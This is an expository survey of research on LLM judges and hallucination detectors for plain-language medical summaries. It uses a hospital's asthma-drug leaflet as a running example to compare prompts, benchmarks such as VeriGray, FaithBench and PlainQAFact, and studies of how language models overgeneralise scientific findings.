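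## How LLM judges err in both directions

An LLM judge can read the whole trial report at once, so there is no need to match sentences in pairs. It also learned a lot of medicine in training and will often recognise that d is true and e is false without a search. But its verdict depends on the wording of the prompt, and it can confuse what it learned in training with what the report contains.

### Two prompts for the leaflet

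A judge's prompt normally contains the source, the text to check, a definition of an error and instructions on how to answer. The hospital might try a strict definition:

> Here is a trial report, followed by one sentence from a leaflet. The sentence is acceptable only if it repeats what the report states. Do not use any other knowledge. Answer "acceptable" or "error".

Or it might try a loose one:

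> Here is a trial report, followed by one sentence from a leaflet. The sentence is an error only if the report contradicts it. Information missing from the report is not an error. Answer "acceptable" or "error".

A judge that followed each prompt to the letter would give these verdicts.

| Sentence | Strict prompt | Loose prompt | Hospital's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| b (a lung disease) | Error | Acceptable | Acceptable |
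| c (prevents attacks) | Error | Acceptable, unless "prevents" means all attacks | Error |
| d (bronchodilator) | Error | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| e (steroid) | Error | Acceptable | Error |
| f (nine hospitals) | Error | Acceptable | Error |

The strict prompt rejects two good sentences, and the loose one lets the errors through.

Sentence b fails the strict prompt only because the report states "asthma" rather than "lung disease". Real judges are sometimes this literal. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared a judge's scores with human ratings of how well a model had interpreted people's remarks. The judge marked down some inferences that people considered sound, often because they were "not explicitly stated". It also gave top marks to some responses that repeated the topic of a remark but barely interpreted it.

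The prompt in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) accepts anything a reader can directly infer from the source, as well as supplementary remarks that make no specific factual claim. It should pass b, which a reader can infer, and probably the hose analogy in g, but it would still reject d.

The looser prompt that Valjakka and colleagues used for quiz answers is safer than the hospital's loose prompt because it also counts a specific detail as an error if the detail is false. A judge with accurate information about the drugs would therefore catch e. It would still have no grounds for rejecting f, because it couldn't check the number of hospitals in an obscure trial.

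Sentence c needs a different instruction. Ding and colleagues told their judges that a sentence may be weaker or less certain than the document but not stronger or more certain. The hospital could add that line to either prompt.

### How much the wording changes

The quiz experiment that showed how sensitive GPT-5.4 is to its prompt also tested six other judges, and they didn't all react the same way. The table totals the results for four of the seven. There were 499 acceptable answers and 401 wrong ones.

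| Judge | False alarms, strict | Errors missed, strict | False alarms, looser | Errors missed, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

The looser prompt brought GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 close together. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, was too lenient and missed 65% of the wrong answers. It had passed a check on six simple cases, so it could apply the looser rule when the answer was easy. A longer version of the looser prompt, with more branches for odd cases, did not consistently improve any of the judges.

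The choice of prompt also matters when LLMs judge summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested three published prompts on several benchmarks. With GPT-4o as the judge, balanced accuracy on one set of summaries was 76%, 83% or 85%, depending on the prompt. On FaithBench, the prompt that had reached 85% came last, with 62.5%. GPT-4o with that same prompt had been used to pick hard articles for FaithBench, which would lower its score there. But OpenAI's o3-mini, which hadn't been used to pick them, showed the same reversal. A prompt that does best on a published benchmark may therefore do badly on the hospital's leaflets.

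Asking a judge to explain its answer before giving it seems to matter less. *FaithLens* (2025) found that this had little or no effect on the scores of the language models it tested. An explanation may still help whoever reviews the flag.

Including the source in the prompt can matter more than the choice of judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave three judges the same texts with and without the source. Balanced accuracy was 57% to 59% without it and 78% to 80% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more didn't make up for a missing source.

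They also found that adding a correct reference summary alongside a news article removed 82% of the precision the judge had gained from the article. The judge may have treated differences from the reference as errors, even though there are many good ways to summarise an article. So the hospital should be wary of pasting an approved leaflet into the prompt as a model answer.

Of the four inputs that Kumar and colleagues compared, stating the requirements the text had to meet reduced false complaints the most, by about 3.6 per error-free answer. This is a good reason to copy the hospital's written rule into the prompt. Numbering the source sentences and making the judge cite one for every complaint cut false complaints by about a seventh. Requiring citations could be risky for the leaflet, because the report has no sentence about hospitals for the judge to cite against f.

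### How well judges find errors in summaries

VeriGray, the benchmark that labels sentences by entailment, shows more directly how judges handle summaries. Ding and colleagues asked each language model to choose a label for one sentence, given the document, the summary and the label definitions. They then reduced the labels to "faithful" and "unfaithful". The scores below leave out sentences that need outside knowledge, have two readings or state no fact.

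| Detector | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved pages | 72.0% | 75.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 69.8% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.7% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 90.1% | 60.4% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 25.7% | 55.4% | 60.8% |

Even the best judge missed more than a quarter of the errors. MiniCheck 7B, a larger version of the small fact-checking model, missed about three-quarters, and almost half of its flags were wrong.

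False alarms were rarer than the precision figures suggest. GPT-5's recall and balanced accuracy imply that it flagged about 6% of the supported sentences. Supported sentences outnumbered errors by about five to one, so these false alarms made up 30% of its flags. DeepSeek-V3 flagged only about 0.5% of the supported sentences.

Retrieved pages helped GPT-5 mainly by reducing false alarms, from about 92 to 72 by the same arithmetic. None of the scored sentences needed outside knowledge, but the scoring method probably explains the drop. Ding and colleagues counted it as a flag when a judge labeled a supported sentence as needing outside knowledge. With the pages, GPT-5 was more often right when it chose that label, so it probably made fewer of these mistakes.

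A live search would probably help less, because the retrieved text came from a small collection of pages that the annotators had saved while labelling, and the right page was often among them. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage over the other judges, because it wrote some of the summaries and was one of five models whose disagreements sent labels back to the annotators for review.

### When outside knowledge goes unnoticed

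The LLM judges in VeriGray had a label for sentences that could be verified as true only with outside knowledge. They seldom identified such sentences and mostly labelled them faithful to the document, so the common complaint that hallucination detectors flag true additions doesn't hold for these judges. Ding and colleagues suspect that the models fail to detect when they are relying on their own knowledge.

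In their golf example, a judge may read "collected his sixth" green jacket as "won his sixth Masters". Sentence d adds a whole definition instead of filling a gap in the report, so a judge might notice the addition more easily.

The quiz results seem to contradict this, since GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the acceptable answers under the strict prompt. But that prompt prohibited outside knowledge, and the reference was only a few words long, whereas VeriGray's judges had a full document and a separate label for outside knowledge. The hospital can't assume its judge will err in a particular direction until it has tested the judge on its own leaflets.

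Passing a true addition by accident also has limited value. If the judge labels d as supported by the report, the hospital gets the right verdict, but nobody looks up the definition, and the judge might have learned the next one incorrectly.

### When the source conflicts with the judge's memory

The background knowledge that helps a judge accept b and d can also make it miss errors such as c. If the trial had found 19% *more* attacks in the tiotropium group, a judge relying on prior information that the drug helps might still accept "The drug cut attacks".

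Ramprasad and Wallace tested this using true claims from Wikipedia and false versions of them. Each claim had an article that supported it, and the articles for the false claims were altered to do so. GPT-4o-mini scored two summaries against each article, one that the article supported and one that it didn't. The unsupported summary was false when the article was true, but factually correct when the article had been altered.

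The judge gave the unsupported summary the higher score in 0.2% of cases with unaltered articles and 3.1% with altered ones, so it still usually followed the article over its own knowledge. But altering the articles also narrowed the average gap between the two scores, which makes it harder to set a pass mark that separates them. A judge can also score the supported summary higher and still pass the unsupported one, and the 3.1% doesn't include such cases.

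A judge's knowledge can also cause false alarms. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had judges mark quiz answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. A judge that followed instructions would accept any answer that matched the new reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Across the judges, accuracy fell especially sharply for answers that matched the altered reference, which they often rejected.

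The judges' loss of accuracy almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with their prior knowledge, so the task itself wasn't too hard for them. Accuracy fell more when altered references named famous people than when they named obscure ones, and it fell less on questions about fast-changing facts than on questions about stable ones. Both patterns suggest that judges rely most on their prior knowledge where it is strongest.

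Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions only partly, from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. When the wrong references were more plausible, the same reasoning prompt reduced the loss slightly.

Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges still have the problem, and some larger Qwen models did worse than smaller ones. But in their own tests, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets of questions. Many of the altered references were also absurd. One changed the answer to a question about a goalkeeper to somebody who had never played football. Real documents are seldom that wrong, so they should cause fewer conflicts. Trials that overturn earlier advice are more worrying, because a judge may have learned the earlier advice in training.

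A milder form of the bias shows up in 2026 models. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had language models turn database entries into sentences. Some entries were true, some had a name or date swapped, and some were fictional. People and LLM judges then rated each text's faithfulness to its entry from 1 to 5.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 rated texts more generously than the human raters did, by 0.35 points on texts from true entries and 0.16 on texts from altered ones. The difference between true and altered entries is small. Asking the model to work out whether the facts were true changed little.

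The choice of judge had a larger effect. On the same texts, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores showed a drop in faithfulness for altered entries three to four times Kimi's. Yet DeepSeek had seemed passable in a general check, where its scores were within one point of the human score on 81% of the texts. A judge's scores can match human scores fairly well overall and still be biased in the comparison that matters. If the hospital wanted to compare leaflets about familiar drugs with leaflets about new ones, it would need human labels for both groups.

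### Showing the judge labelled examples

The biggest improvement on FaithBench came from FaithJudge, a method from Tamber and colleagues that gives the judge human labels for other summaries of the same article. The version of FaithBench they used has 75 articles, each summarized by ten language models. To judge one summary, FaithJudge receives the article and the other nine summaries, with the passages that annotators marked and the label for each.

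With examples, o3-mini at its high reasoning setting reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best judge without them. GPT-4o improved from a best score of 65.9% to 79.5%, while the small Llama-3.1-8B didn't improve. A majority vote among several judges was no more accurate than o3-mini alone.

These scores are much higher than the 45% to 58% that FaithBench reported for other detectors, but partly because the two were scored differently. Tamber and colleagues left out summaries whose worst problem was benign or questionable, while FaithBench included them. FaithJudge's results are also broken down by label.

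| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 (13%) |

The judge still missed 74 of the 396 clear hallucinations. It also flagged 40% of the benign summaries, the group most like a leaflet with a correct definition. Because the judge was inconsistent about benign summaries, balanced accuracy falls from 84% to 80% if they count as acceptable, and by nearly as much if they count as errors.

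Giving FaithJudge a separate "benign" label didn't solve this. It used the label for only 10 of the 84 benign summaries and called 51 others consistent. Judges in VeriGray similarly tended to treat outside knowledge as if it were in the document.

The main drawback is the labelling. People would have to mark and label nine other rewrites of the trial report before the judge checked the tenth, which they could check themselves in much less time. With fewer examples, the judge misses more errors. Labels for one report also can't serve as same-source examples for the next. FaithJudge makes sense if the hospital wants to compare many models or prompts on a fixed set of reports, which is how Tamber and colleagues use it.

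General worked examples, like the nine Seo and colleagues used, are more practical for a steady flow of new reports because they don't have to come from the same document. The hospital could write a similar set from leaflets its pharmacists have already checked, and include a correct definition, a fair rounding and a distortion like c.

### Newer judges and disputed labels

Tests of LLM judges on summaries have not kept up with the latest models. GPT-5, the best judge in VeriGray, dates from 2025, and o3-mini is older. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared two open models, Qwen3-32B (2025) and Llama-3.1-8B (2024), with one person's labels for 492 summary sentences. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%.

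The tests that identify their judges as 2026 models mostly cover tasks other than summarization. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged quiz answers, and Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 judged sentences written from database entries. On 108 of those texts that Kochelka and colleagues held out while tuning the prompt, each of the three gave the exact human score about 70% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 48% of the time, even though they had tuned the prompt with it as the judge. Newer judges may well find more errors in summaries than GPT-5 did, but we can't tell from these results how many more.

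Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the labels. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers planted a false claim and had judges check answers against source passages. The automatic label recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted claim, but the judges had to look for any factual error, so a judge that found a different, real error appeared to have raised a false alarm. People reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found that the judges had been right to flag all of them.

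## Checking added explanations against outside evidence

A pharmacist reviewing the leaflet would check sentence a against the trial report and look up sentence d in a drug reference. Most detectors check every sentence against the same evidence. A detector that has only the report flags the correct definition in d, while one that has only a medical library can't verify the trial's findings.

Many medical systems still check everything against the source. *AgenticSum* (2026) describes a system for clinical text that treats the source document as the "sole ground truth" when deciding whether a sentence is supported. That suits a summary of a patient's notes but is harder to defend for explanatory text. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research papers, used a panel of language models to check facts from plain-language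 summaries against each paper's title and abstract. A fact scores 0 if all the judges call it a hallucination and 100 if none does. The study acknowledges that a correct statement can be unfaithful because the source lacks it, so a good definition added to a summary could score 0. A larger panel wouldn't help, because each judge would correctly find that the definition isn't in the source.

Some detectors learn this rule in training. For *HalluGuard* (2025), a language model wrote claims that a passage supports, claims that contradict it, and plausible claims that require "external knowledge" to verify. The training data label the last kind as hallucinated, whether or not they are true. A detector trained on this data is likely to flag d.

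The opposite default can let invented details through. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a claim only when the evidence against it passes a threshold, and then changes as little as possible. With a drug reference as the evidence, this method would keep d and correct e. But it would also keep f, because no drug reference contradicts an invented number of hospitals.

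### What a claim is about

The hospital's rule avoids both problems by separating claims about the source from claims about the world. A textbook can settle claims about the world, such as d and e, but not f.

| Sentence | In the report? | What the claim is about | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (cut attacks by about a fifth) | Yes | The trial | Trial report |
| c (prevents attacks) | Only in a weaker form | How well the drug works | Trial report |
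| d (bronchodilator) | No | The world | Drug formulary |
| e (steroid) | No | The world | Drug formulary |
| f (nine hospitals) | No | The trial | Trial report |

A program can easily estimate whether a sentence's content appears in the report, but sorting sentences this way would send f to the textbook along with the definitions, because d, e and f are all missing from the report. Searching the textbook for f would be a waste at best, and at worst a page about another trial would make the invented claim look supported.

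A better test is whether somebody could have checked the sentence before the trial. Any pharmacist could have confirmed d and rejected e, but nobody could have known how many hospitals would take part or how many attacks there would be.

Sentence c, "Tiotropium prevents attacks in people with asthma", needs an exception. Somebody could have written it years before the trial and looked for evidence in other studies, but a patient reading the leaflet will assume the trial found this. Under clause 3 of the hospital's rule, c is therefore checked against the report.

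One sentence can also contain both an added explanation and a claim about the report's findings. In "Tiotropium, which opens the airways, cut attacks by about a fifth", the part between the commas has to be checked against the formulary and the rest against the report. A checker that uses only one of these sources for the whole sentence will get one part wrong, so it has to split the sentence first.

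### How PlainQAFact sorts and checks sentences

*PlainQAFact* (2025) introduced an automatic measure that selects evidence for each sentence in a plain-language summary of medical research. Its dataset, PlainFact, has 200 summaries and 2,740 sentences. Experts labelled each sentence as either a simplified version of something in the research abstract or an explanation, such as a definition or background.

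Explanations made up 44% of the sentences, or about 1,200. Two-thirds of these (roughly 800, or 29% of the text) had no matching sentence in the abstract, so a detector given only the abstract has nothing to check them against. Additions like d are a large part of this kind of writing.

PlainQAFact works in four steps:

1. A classifier trained on PlainFact decides whether a sentence restates the abstract or explains something.
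2. If the sentence explains something, a search finds relevant passages in medical textbooks and in StatPearls, an online library of articles for clinicians. PlainQAFact adds these passages to the abstract. A sentence that restates the abstract is checked against the abstract alone.
3. Language models write questions about the sentence, answer them from the evidence and compare the answers with the sentence, as other question-based checks do.
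4. PlainQAFact combines the scores for the two kinds of sentence into one score for the summary.

If a summary has n<sub>r</sub> restating sentences with an average score of Q<sub>r</sub>, and n<sub>e</sub> explanations with an average score of Q<sub>e</sub>, the combined score is:

score = (n<sub>r</sub>Q<sub>r</sub> + n<sub>e</sub>Q<sub>e</sub>) / (n<sub>r</sub> + n<sub>e</sub>)

The table shows how this might work on the leaflet, with invented answers and scores.

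| Sentence | Evidence | Answer in the sentence | Answer from the evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Report | about a fifth | 19% | 0.8 |
| b | Report | a lung disease | moderate asthma | 0.7 |
| d | Report and library | a bronchodilator | a long-acting bronchodilator | 0.9 |
| e | Report and library | a steroid | a long-acting bronchodilator | 0.1 |
| f | Report and library | nine | unanswerable | 0 |

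The checker can answer "What is tiotropium?" from the library, which it couldn't do from the trial report. Sentences d and e now get very different scores.

A leaflet made up of a, b and d would score (2 × 0.75 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.80. Replacing d with e would lower the score to 0.53. The difference would be smaller in a longer leaflet. With ten restating sentences that average 0.75, the score would be 0.76 with d and 0.69 with e. The combined score may be useful for comparing summarisation systems, but an editor needs the score for each sentence to find the false definition.

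Sorting doesn't solve every problem. The distortion in sentence c may pass whichever evidence the classifier selects, because the library supports a loose reading of it and the questions about the report probably won't test the verb "prevents". Sentence f scores 0 in the table only because the search didn't find the wrong trial.

### What the outside evidence added

PlainQAFact was tested on false sentences generated by machine from the PlainFact summaries. AUROC measured how well it separated errors from acceptable text.

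| Text tested | Evidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Abstract only | 0.727 |
| Explanations | Abstract, textbooks and StatPearls | 0.810 |
| Both kinds | Outside evidence for every sentence | 0.932 |
| Both kinds | Outside evidence for explanations only | 0.964 |

The textbooks and StatPearls clearly helped with explanations, but using them for every sentence did more harm than good. When PlainQAFact checked only the explanations against them, the share of pairs it put in the wrong order fell from 6.8% to 3.6%. Checking every sentence this way probably did harm because these sources also contain results from other studies. If the question is "By how much did the drug cut attacks?", a textbook passage about an earlier trial may give a different percentage, making the correct 19% look wrong.

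The score of 0.727 with only the abstract is surprisingly high, given that most explanations have no counterpart there. Chance is 0.5, so nearly three-quarters of the improvement over chance came without outside evidence. Perhaps the machine-made errors often conflicted with something in the abstract or read oddly. Sentence e does neither, so a test with more errors like it would probably show a bigger benefit from the library.

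QAFactEval, the older question-based check that uses only the source, matched PlainQAFact on the overall score. This doesn't show that outside evidence is unnecessary, because overall scores were so close to 1 that PlainQAFact had little room to do better. QAFactEval would give d and e the same score, because the trial report doesn't describe the drug. An evaluator who cares about definitions should ask for a separate score on explanations.

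On explanations, GPT-4o did better than PlainQAFact, with an AUROC of 0.887, though its results varied more. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer models probably have more medical knowledge, so a hospital choosing a checker today would have good reason to try a language model first. The hospital should still give the model the relevant formulary entry, because otherwise the reviewer has no source to check the verdict against, and the model may miss a recent change to a drug's approved uses.

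The sorting step also depends on labels that people found hard to assign. Annotators agreed only moderately on whether a sentence restates or explains, with a kappa of 0.43. Because the two labels were almost equally common, this means that two annotators chose the same label for about 72% of sentences. Some disagreement is inevitable with sentences that do both, like the one that gives the trial result and mentions that the drug opens the airways. But a classifier can't be much more reliable than the labels it learned from, and nobody can measure its accuracy well against unreliable labels.

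The hospital could try the method with little effort, since its developers released it as a Python package with ready-made indexes of the textbooks and StatPearls. The hospital would have to replace those indexes with an index of its own formulary, because its rule allows no other medical reference.

### Why the score fell on text from language models

PlainQAFact did much worse on FareBio, a set of plain-language summaries written by language models. Its AUROC there was 0.661, so it ranked an error as more suspect than an acceptable text only about two times in three. This result is more relevant to the hospital, which also uses a language model to write its leaflets.

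Bad sorting could account for part of the fall from 0.964 to 0.661, because the classifier was trained on PlainFact and language models may phrase their explanations differently. But the earlier results suggest that sorting can't account for most of the fall, which is about 0.30. On PlainFact, sending every sentence to the library, the worst mistake the classifier could make with restating sentences, lowered the score by only 0.032. Withholding the library from explanations lowered the score on those sentences by 0.083.

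A more likely cause is that natural errors are harder to find than planted ones. A program that plants errors usually changes something definite, such as a name or the direction of a result. A language model is more likely to leave out a condition or state a finding too strongly, which may not change the answer to any of the questions. Someone could test this by planting machine-made errors in the acceptable FareBio sentences. If PlainQAFact found them as easily as it found the planted errors in PlainFact, the type of error would explain the fall.

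The labels could matter too. If annotators compare a summary only with the research paper, they will mark a true definition that isn't in the paper as unfaithful. If a checker looks the definition up and accepts it, that correct decision counts as an error. To test for this, someone could look up each explanation that the checker accepted and the annotators rejected. Until someone separates these causes, a hospital shouldn't assume that the score of 0.964 will carry over to its leaflets.

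### What medical readers found in added text

In *FactPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined additions that language models made on their own, with no planted errors. They had GPT-4 and two small models, Llama-2 and Alpaca, each rewrite 115 medical trial abstracts in plain language. Two fifth-year medical students then highlighted any words that added to or changed the information in the abstract, judged whether each addition was factual, and gave their reasons in writing.

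The students first decided what was new and then whether it was true, which is a useful way to divide the work. When both worked on the same 75 summaries, they agreed fairly well about which sentences contained additions, with a kappa of 0.65. On the 48 additions that both had highlighted, their kappa for correctness was 0.86. For a yes-or-no question, those kappas correspond to agreement about 82% and 93% of the time. The second figure may be too high, since additions that both students noticed were probably the clearer ones. Still, the results suggest that people find it harder to spot an addition than to judge whether it is correct.

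Separately, the students rated how accurately each summary described the trial's participants, treatment, comparison, outcomes and results. The ratings ran from 1 (missing) to 4 (accurate).

| Model | False additions | Summaries with a false addition | Average rating for trial details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 8 | 7.0% | 3.53 |
| GPT-4 | 53 | 31.3% | 3.33 |
| Llama-2 | 57 | 38.3% | 3.00 |

Alpaca had the fewest false additions, but it mostly copied the abstracts, which gave it few chances to add errors, and its summaries were slightly harder to read than the originals. GPT-4 and Llama-2 reworded much more and lowered the reading level by almost three school grades. A low count of false additions is therefore only a good result if the summary is also easier to read. The count also doesn't show what share of the additions were false. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, and current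 ones probably make fewer mistakes of this kind.

Joseph and colleagues didn't test automatic detectors on the additions, because that would have required outside evidence. But the average detector scores they published for each model's summaries suggest that source-only checks handle explanatory writing badly. The students rated the accuracy of GPT-4's trial details closer to Alpaca's than to Llama-2's. On QAFactEval's five-point scale, however, GPT-4 averaged 1.98, barely above Llama-2, the least accurate model, at 1.89. Alpaca, which copied from the source, averaged 3.68. GPT-4's false additions justify some of its gap with Alpaca, but Llama-2 had about as many and also described the trials less accurately. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have been stricter than people because of simplified wording and accurate explanations.

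### Additions that look like background

Examples from *FactPICO* show where a separate check on additions works well. GPT-4 explained whiplash as an injury that happens when the head jerks hard, and a student accepted the explanation as correct. The student also accepted Llama-2's replacement of "third molars" with "wisdom teeth". The hospital could check that replacement in an English dictionary, without its formulary, because the two terms have the same meaning.

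Other additions look like definitions but are claims about a study. One abstract described a study that set out to test whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats. Llama-2 introduced raloxifene as a medicine that can help prevent diabetes from weakening bones. This sentence has the same form as d, so a program that sorts by form would check it against a textbook. The student rejected it after seeing that the abstract stated only the study's aim.

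In another case, an overstatement passed the outside check. The abstract reported early evidence that NicVAX, a vaccine against nicotine, might help smokers quit, and GPT-4 concluded that the vaccine could be "a good way to help people stop smoking". A project poster by Joseph and colleagues shows that the student annotator called this a true fact, but noted that the abstract claimed only a "proof-of-concept". The addition passed because the student was asked whether it was factual. It should have failed as a claim about the trial, and it also looks doubtful as a claim about the world, because the vaccine's developer, Nabi Biopharmaceuticals, announced in 2011 that the vaccine had done no better than placebo in two larger trials.

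A single label for "factual" can also hide the reason for a verdict. One abstract reported that morphine injections into the knee worked as well as a steroid for arthritis pain and had fewer side effects. GPT-4 ended its summary by suggesting that such an injection could help "granny or grandpa". The student admitted that this was technically true but marked it as non-factual because it was bad advice. Under the hospital's rule, the sentence fails for giving treatment advice and doesn't have to be marked false.

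*PERCS* (2025), another dataset of plain-language medical summaries, labels errors in new information more specifically, as incorrect definitions, synonyms or background. These labels help an editor decide what to look up. An editor can check a suspect synonym in a dictionary or formulary, while suspect background may turn out to be a claim about the treatment. The guidelines tell annotators to rely on the abstract and their own medical expertise. Expertise helps them notice errors, but the hospital should also have its annotators record the formulary entry so that a colleague can check the decision.

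When it isn't clear which kind of claim a sentence makes, the hospital should check it against the trial report first, because wrongly using a textbook can do more harm. Checking d against the report by mistake raises a false alarm, which a pharmacist can clear in a minute by opening the formulary. But if the checker compares c with a textbook by mistake, it may accept the claim, and the next person to read it could be a patient deciding whether to stop using an inhaler.

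## Telling fair simplification from distortion

A detector that allows rewording will accept sentence a, "Over three months the drug cut attacks by about a fifth", but it may also accept sentence c, "Tiotropium prevents attacks in people with asthma", so it needs a separate check for distortion.

### What to compare with the source

Seven comparisons cover the common kinds of distortion.

| What to check | Fair | Distorted |
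|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with moderate asthma had fewer attacks. | Anyone with asthma will have fewer attacks. |
| Size of effect | Attacks fell by about a fifth. | Attacks almost stopped. |
| Certainty | In one trial, the drug cut attacks. | Scientists have proved that the drug works. |
| Time | There were fewer attacks over three months. | The drug keeps attacks down for years. |
| Cause or association | People who used their inhaler daily had fewer attacks. | Using an inhaler daily cuts attacks. |
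| Comparison group | The drug worked better than a placebo. | The drug worked better than the usual inhaler. |
| Omission | People added the drug to their usual inhaler. | People took the drug for their asthma. |

The row on cause is for a different source, a survey of inhaler use. Unlike a trial with a placebo group, a survey can't show that the inhaler caused the difference, because people who remember their inhaler every day may differ from other people in many ways.

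Sentence c fails on population, size and omission, and it also drops the 12 weeks. Sentence a doesn't mention the usual inhaler either, which is harmless if the leaflet mentions it nearby. A reviewer should therefore check the whole leaflet for the missing information before marking a sentence as wrong.

Real distortions often combine several of these changes. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give an example from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The original conclusion was that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in these patients. The summary omitted the doses, the 26 weeks,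 the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added "safe", which wasn't in the conclusion.

A short omission can distort meaning just as much. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a licence that lets people add cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence leaves out those four words, so it seems to allow changes to the original version too, which the licence implicitly forbids. A detector that rewards copying would probably pass it, because nearly all the remaining words match the source.

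A model can also understate a source's certainty. In another of their examples, a medical text reported "no difference" in operating time, and a model turned that finding into a statement that there was not enough evidence to tell.

### How often language models widen a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee asked ten language models to summarise 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals. Some of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles, which brought the total to 4,900 summaries. Coders marked a text as "generalised" if its results included at least one of the following:

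- a generic, which is a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation to act

The table shows the share of texts with a generalised conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts and the newer models.

| Text | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
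| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89% | 93% |

Only 80 of the abstracts had a restricted conclusion that a model could widen. LLaMA 3.3 widened 71 of them and ChatGPT-4o widened 48. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the opposite change was much rarer, but only 20 abstracts had a broad conclusion to narrow. ChatGPT-4.5 widened 26 of the 80 (33%) and narrowed 5 of the 20 (25%). Those similar rates look more like general imprecision about scope than a bias towards broad claims. The rates for LLaMA 3.3 were 89% and 10%, a gap that is hard to explain without a bias.

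The study found no significant difference in breadth between the Claude models' summaries and the original abstracts, and it recommends Claude for this work. But the evidence for preferring Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak, because it produced only one fewer generalised summary than ChatGPT-4.5, whose summaries the study found significantly broader than the abstracts.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly. Nobody knows why this happened. A hospital would probably do better to ask the models to keep specific details, such as the population studied and the length of the trial.

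For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared three of the models with NEJM Journal Watch, a service in which medical experts summarise research for other doctors. The experts' summaries contained generalised conclusions about as often as the articles did. The odds of a summary containing one were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, that odds ratio would put the models at 76%, which is about twice as often, not five times. Press officers might do worse than these experts. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that the media inflate around 30% of scientific findings.

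That paper is the closest follow-up from 2026, though it measures something different. It tests whether language models keep the original degree of certainty when they rewrite scientific and medical texts, and it finds that they systematically fail to. Instructions in the prompt reduced the problem without removing it. In medical tasks, the shifts in certainty also built up over repeated rewriting, so the hospital should compare every draft with the trial report, not just with the previous draft.

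The two studies seem to disagree about one remedy. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output least random, because it cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7. *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and is normally equivalent to temperature 0, made changes in certainty more common, mainly towards greater certainty. Both results could be right, because the first study counted grammatical forms and the second measured certainty. A low temperature may give the leaflet fewer generics but more overconfident claims.

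### Does a generic sentence claim too much?

One objection to these numbers is that a generic needn't apply to everyone. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues point out in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* that "birds can fly" is true even though penguins can't. Sentence c might likewise mean only that tiotropium generally makes attacks less common.

Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generics can be justified and can make science easier to understand. They counted broader claims as errors without checking whether the evidence supported them, reasoning that a user who asks for a summary wants the original conclusion. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a blog post about the study, Grawitch replies that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose.

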